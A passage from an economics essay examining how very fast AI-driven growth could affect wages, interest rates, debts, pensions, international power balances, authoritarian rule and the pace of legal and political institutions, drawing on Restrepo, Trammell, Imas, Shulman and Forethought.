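where *A* is the output from one unit of computing and *C*(*s*) is the amount of computing that would replace the worker. If machines do some of every kind of work, total output is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s C(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

where *Q* is all the computing in the economy and *H*(*s*) is the number of people with each skill. Output keeps growing as long as *Q* does, but wages stop growing. When people and computers contribute equally, wages are half of all income. Ten doublings of computing later they are 0.1%, which would take ten years in one economy and ten months in the other.

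Better software would not necessarily lower these wages. If it halved the computing needed for every task, *C*(*s*) would halve, but each unit of computing would produce twice as much, so pay would stay the same. Workers' pay would fall if software improved faster at their jobs than at other jobs.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up at least as high as before AI. Suppose a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a region without AI and worked as people do today. If they could produce more there than they earned in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. An efficient economy would have no such gain left to make, so as a group they must already earn at least as much as they did before AI.

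The argument fails if land, energy or ore is scarce, because the region without AI would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand their supply, and that the combined income from wages and land would rise even if it didn't. But sunlit land would be scarce after eight or ten doublings, and a higher combined income would do little for workers who own no land. Even without such scarcity, individual workers can lose, since the result covers only the total.

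People might keep some jobs because the economy can grow without more of that work. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and live performance. The cost of the computing that could do these jobs would still cap their pay, and people would keep them only because they worked for less than that.

### Why wages might rise first

During the early construction boom, owners of new factories would compete for workers. People who could do things machines couldn't would become more valuable as the other inputs to their work became plentiful. What eventually happens to workers depends on what is holding automation back.

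If computing is scarce, companies first automate the tasks that need the least of it. Wages for a particular skill can fall for a while as companies automate its easier tasks, but they change gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and software is the obstacle, a job can disappear as soon as a program can do it. Once programs can do the last task that needs a person's skill, the wage for that skill drops immediately to the cost of the computing.

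Sudden job loss is more likely if the economy doubles every month than if it doubles every year. If automating a job becomes profitable only after computing has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, the worker has ten years' notice with yearly doubling and ten months' notice with monthly doubling. A three-year apprenticeship would span three doublings in the first economy and 36 in the second.

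Slow change also has dangers, which Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and Philip Trammell discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026. Imas gave the example of American telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared over the two decades after 1920. Most found other work, but at lower pay. Imas thinks governments would respond to a sudden jump in unemployment, as they did during the Covid pandemic, but fears they would not respond to a slow loss of good jobs.

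Patel raised a related worry, that AI might put many people out of work without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thinks this could happen only if AI were just slightly cheaper than the people it replaced. Technology that can automate so many jobs would probably also make output grow quickly.

### What people would still buy from people

Imas expects human involvement to stay scarce. The "relational sector" includes anything buyers value more because a person took part in it. For example, a machine might do all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, but patients might still pay for a person to explain the result and comfort them.

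In one experiment, Imas and colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people bid much more if a human had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human print fell sharply, while bids for the AI print didn't change. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. That supports the idea of a relational sector, but art is where we would most expect such a preference. Imas says nobody has the data to tell how many other jobs the sector covers.

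Trammell expects the relational sector to stay small. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that once horses, yurts and yoghurt were abundant, people would spend everything on singers. In fact, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. If AI keeps producing new kinds of goods, labour's share of income could fall towards zero even if everybody enjoyed live music.

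Shulman doubts that people would insist on humans even for childcare. Looking after one child around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks. If incomes were roughly equal, parents would have to work about an hour for every hour of care they bought, perhaps by minding somebody else's children. A capable robot would always be available, would know the child well and would cost almost nothing compared with human carers. I find the argument about cost stronger than the assumption that parents would trust the robot. They could judge that only after seeing many children grow up with one, which takes about two decades however fast the economy grows.

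### Interest rates, debts, houses and pensions

People who expect to be twice as rich next year have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a high return. The Ramsey rule is the reinvestment formula used for Binder's economy, solved for the interest rate:

$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

Here *g* is growth in consumption per person, ρ is again impatience, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value. The table sets ρ at 1% a year and converts the results to ordinary compound rates.

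| Growth in consumption per person | Real interest rate, η = 1 | Real interest rate, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 3% a year | 4% a year |
| 30% a year | 31% a year | 50% a year |
| Doubling every year | 102% a year | 186% a year |
| Doubling every month | 100% a month | 183% a month |

If $100 of machinery can become $200 of machinery in a year, no investor will lend $100 for a return of $5.

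But investors' returns also depend on the price of the machinery. Trammell gives the example of a robot that can turn into 100 robots in a year, which is an interest rate of about 10,000% measured in robots. If the price of a robot falls by 98% that year relative to the things people consume, the investor has only doubled their money, and if it falls by 99%, they have gained nothing. Physical output could therefore double every year with ordinary interest rates if people spent nearly all their money on human services. With machine-made goods at 5% of spending, the rule gives a rate of only about 6% even if their output doubles every year.

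If consumption doubled every year, old debts at fixed rates would shrink almost to nothing relative to GDP. A government that owed a year's GDP at a real rate of 2% would owe about 3.5% of GDP after five years. The lenders would bear the loss. A promise of $100 in ten years is worth $68 today at 4% interest and ten cents at 100%. New borrowing would be much harder. With η at 1.5, if a government kept refinancing its debt without paying any of it off, the debt would grow 43% a year relative to GDP.

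House prices would depend on rents. A house whose rent never rises is worth 25 years' rent at an interest rate of 4%, but only one year's rent at 100%. If rents doubled every year with the economy, house prices could keep up, but Patel and Trammell doubt that ordinary houses would share in the growth. The value of these houses comes largely from being near other people, which is of little use for a robot factory. At 100% interest, a new buyer with a $300,000 mortgage would owe about $300,000 in interest in the first year.

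Pensions that depend on payroll taxes would lose their funding as labour's share of income fell, unless governments taxed capital or natural resources instead. A fixed pension would still buy at least as many manufactured goods, but steadily less human care. If the economy doubled every month, even annual adjustments to match average incomes would come too late, since incomes would grow 4,096-fold between adjustments.

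High returns would help anyone with savings in the right assets. Trammell thinks a small holding could protect many people who lose their wages, and advises poor countries to start buying shares in the global economy now, through a national fund or subsidies to their citizens. This works only if they can buy shares in the companies that gain most. Trammell estimates that, excluding the smallest companies, privately held firms make up well under 20% of the value of American companies, and expects the leading AI companies to sell shares to the public. Investors who don't own shares in the companies that gain most could still fall far behind.

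### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If two countries' economies both double every year and one starts two years earlier, it produces four times as much as the other. If they double every month, a two-year lead is 24 doublings, so the leader would produce about 17 million times as much. The gap could never get that wide on Earth, because the leader would run out of sunlight after about 13 doublings. It would have to expand into space to keep its full lead.

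If two economies double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so a head start alone doesn't let one country keep pulling away. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) therefore starts from hyperbolic growth, in which a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output and the rest has 40%, they don't trade, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its size. By the time the formula gives infinite output for the larger bloc, the smaller one's output has only tripled.

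The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded freely with one another. To outgrow the rest of the world despite such trade, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have between them. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the US share to about 70%.

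No country makes everything it needs, however, and leaving world trade would greatly reduce output. In Forethought's illustration, output falls to a third of its previous level on both sides. Faster growth makes isolation less damaging to the leader because it recovers sooner. Recovery would take 19 months if its economy doubled every year and about seven weeks if it doubled every month.

Forethought thinks the strongest objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. They can take apart an imported robot, steal designs or train their own AI on the output of the leader's. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. If a German factory used an American system to learn how to build robots, those robots and the ones they built next would be in Germany. Blocking such sales would take a large, coordinated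 effort and reduce the leader's own income. Forethought thinks the most likely case is an alliance that extends today's controls on chip exports.

Copying a leader's designs does less to keep rivals from falling behind when growth is fast. A rival that needs six months to copy a design falls behind by a factor of 1.4 if the leader's economy doubles every year, but by a factor of 64 if it doubles every month.

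Members of a winning bloc might also hesitate for fear that some of them would later leave the others behind. If 51 people out of 100 can leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then leave the other 25 behind. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them, and a single national government could forbid its regions to break away.

Forethought leaves military intervention out of its argument, but rivals who saw themselves falling behind could attack power lines, chip plants or ports before the gap became too wide. A larger economy doesn't necessarily remove that threat. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons still deter an attack. The notes to Forethought's podcast with Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead and be enough for military dominance. I doubt that twice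 the GDP would be enough against a nuclear power.

Shulman describes how a country with a much larger lead could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile and send tiny drones to find and disable nuclear weapons on the ground. This could let it disarm a rival with few casualties on either side. A fourfold lead probably wouldn't be enough for this, but a lead of several thousandfold might be. Monthly doubling is therefore far more dangerous to the balance of power, because it would give a country only a year ahead a lead of that size.

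The leader might gain a lasting advantage without fighting. Most sunlight falls on oceans and Antarctica, and no state owns the asteroids. Shulman warns that a country with a year's head start at monthly doubling could fill these places with its own machines first. Its advantage could outlast its technological lead, because other countries would eventually have the same robots but nowhere left to put them. He suggests that countries whose help the leader needs now, such as the Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machines, should seek treaty guarantees against this while they still have leverage.

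### Rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives even dictators a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their citizens, and Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

As with oil, the outcome would depend on institutions. Shulman points out that Norway and Alaska share their oil revenue widely, while small elites elsewhere steal much of it. He expects democracies to share more than they do now. If people could earn $500,000 a year by working but receive $100 million from a public share of natural resources, they would vote for the share. Governments could raise the money by auctioning the right to use land or sunlight, which would discourage work and investment far less than high taxes on wages and profits.

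The share of world output needed to prevent poverty would fall quickly. World output per person is now about $14,000 a year. Once output had grown a hundredfold, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone that much. This growth takes 6.6 doublings, which is between six and seven years if output doubles every year, or between six and seven months if it doubles every month. Whether everyone received the money would depend on who controlled the other 99%.

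Rulers could also build control into the machines, with robot police that obey only a president or that need the agreement of a parliament or a court. Shulman fears that whichever arrangement came first would be very hard to change, since a population can't overthrow a government whose security forces never desert. He hopes that people could at least emigrate, because a dictator would lose little by letting them go. A legislature might have several sessions to settle these rules if the economy doubled every year, but it would have to settle them beforehand if the economy doubled every month.

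### Elections, courts and permits

The table shows how much output would grow in the time some ordinary procedures take. The durations for the permit and the court case are illustrative.

| Procedure | Growth at 3.1% a year | Growth at one doubling a year | Growth at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building permit, six months | 1.5% | 1.4-fold | 64-fold |
| Annual budget | 3.1% | 2-fold | 4,096-fold |
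| Court case with appeals, three years | 10% | 8-fold | 69 billion-fold |
| US presidential term, four years | 13% | 16-fold | 280 trillion-fold |
| Negotiating the UN Law of the Sea, 1973–1982 | 32% | 512-fold | 3 × 10³²-fold |

The last three figures in the monthly column can't happen on Earth, because growth would reach the planet's limits before the case, the term or the negotiation ended. Shulman compares this to a British prime minister elected in 1800 still being in office today because the next election isn't due yet.

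AI could speed up some legal and government work. Shulman expects cheap AI lawyers to handle paperwork and AI advisers to help officials and voters. If the law required humans to make certain decisions, he thinks they would mostly sign whatever their AI advisers had prepared, as ministers and chief executives already do with their staff's work. Companies whose human managers insisted on thinking everything through would lose business to faster rivals. People could therefore keep the formal power to decide while losing control of the results. Voters would still need time to live with a policy before they could judge it.

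Governments might get little warning of explosive growth from growth statistics. Shulman argues that it could still come even though it isn't visible yet, because computers have so far done only a small share of all tasks. Doubling the amount of computing has therefore raised the industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. Ten million new chips, each equivalent to one brain, would also add little to a world with eight billion people. Both conditions could change within a few years as AI learned to do more jobs and chip production grew. A government that waited to see faster growth in the statistics would be late in starting to design an inspection system.

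### Whether societies would choose to slow down

People might refuse to live with such rapid change, but Binder argues that "someone would say yes", because an automated industry could start almost anywhere and a country that allowed it would soon be far richer than its neighbours. The United Arab Emirates, for example, produces about half a per cent of world output. If its economy doubled every year, it would match the world's present output in less than eight years. Binder also told Moorhouse that holding growth down is unstable because countries compete.

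Critics of this view can point to nuclear power, which many countries restricted even though it was safer than coal. Shulman replies that countries that kept it gained only somewhat cheaper electricity, which they couldn't ship around the world, and that no country lost the Cold War for lack of civilian reactors. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because they offered a military advantage with no substitute, and every great power either built them or relied on an ally's. Automated industry would offer both military power and enormous wealth. Shulman therefore expects places such as Dubai, which already approve construction quickly, to become havens for it, and stricter countries to relax their rules in response.

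In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. The votes are good evidence that cheap construction and eager investors don't guarantee permission to build. They are weaker evidence that a whole country would hold back, because a town that turns down a data centre gives up only some tax revenue, and the company can build it elsewhere.

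Rising wealth could strengthen the case for caution. People who already have plenty gain less from another doubling and have more to lose in a disaster, so they should be willing to give up more growth for safety. But Trammell told Epoch AI that new goods can reverse this. A cure for ageing, for instance, might make people impatient for the next doubling however rich they were. Shulman expects voters to want growth to continue if it will soon bring cures for diseases that are killing people.

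O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that societies should give up the goal of endless growth before they build such systems. They want economies to aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits, and would cap resource use so that efficiency gains couldn't lead to more consumption. They would also treat AI as a commons and favour tools over systems that act on their own. A cap on energy would directly limit physical output but leave room for better medicine or software. O'Neill and colleagues also cite evidence that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met. If so, the world would need much less than Binder's tenfold increase in output. But a cap in one country wouldn't stop another from expanding, so their proposal depends on international agreement.

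Shulman thinks such an agreement is possible, because every government should fear losing a race more than it would enjoy winning one. He hopes it would keep growth below its maximum speed, for example at one doubling a year instead of one a month, but doubts it would slow growth much more than that. Because governments fear losing, they would also suspect one another of cheating.

How fast a cheating country could grow therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a country secretly starts with 1% as much automated industry as all other countries combined, and the others don't grow. If its industry doubles every year, it needs more than six and a half years to catch up, and its mines and power stations would be visible from space long before that. If its industry doubles every month, it needs less than seven months, and inspectors who came once a year could arrive after it had overtaken everyone.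 An agreement would be much easier to enforce if countries made it while nobody could double faster than once a year, rather than after somebody had learned to double every month.
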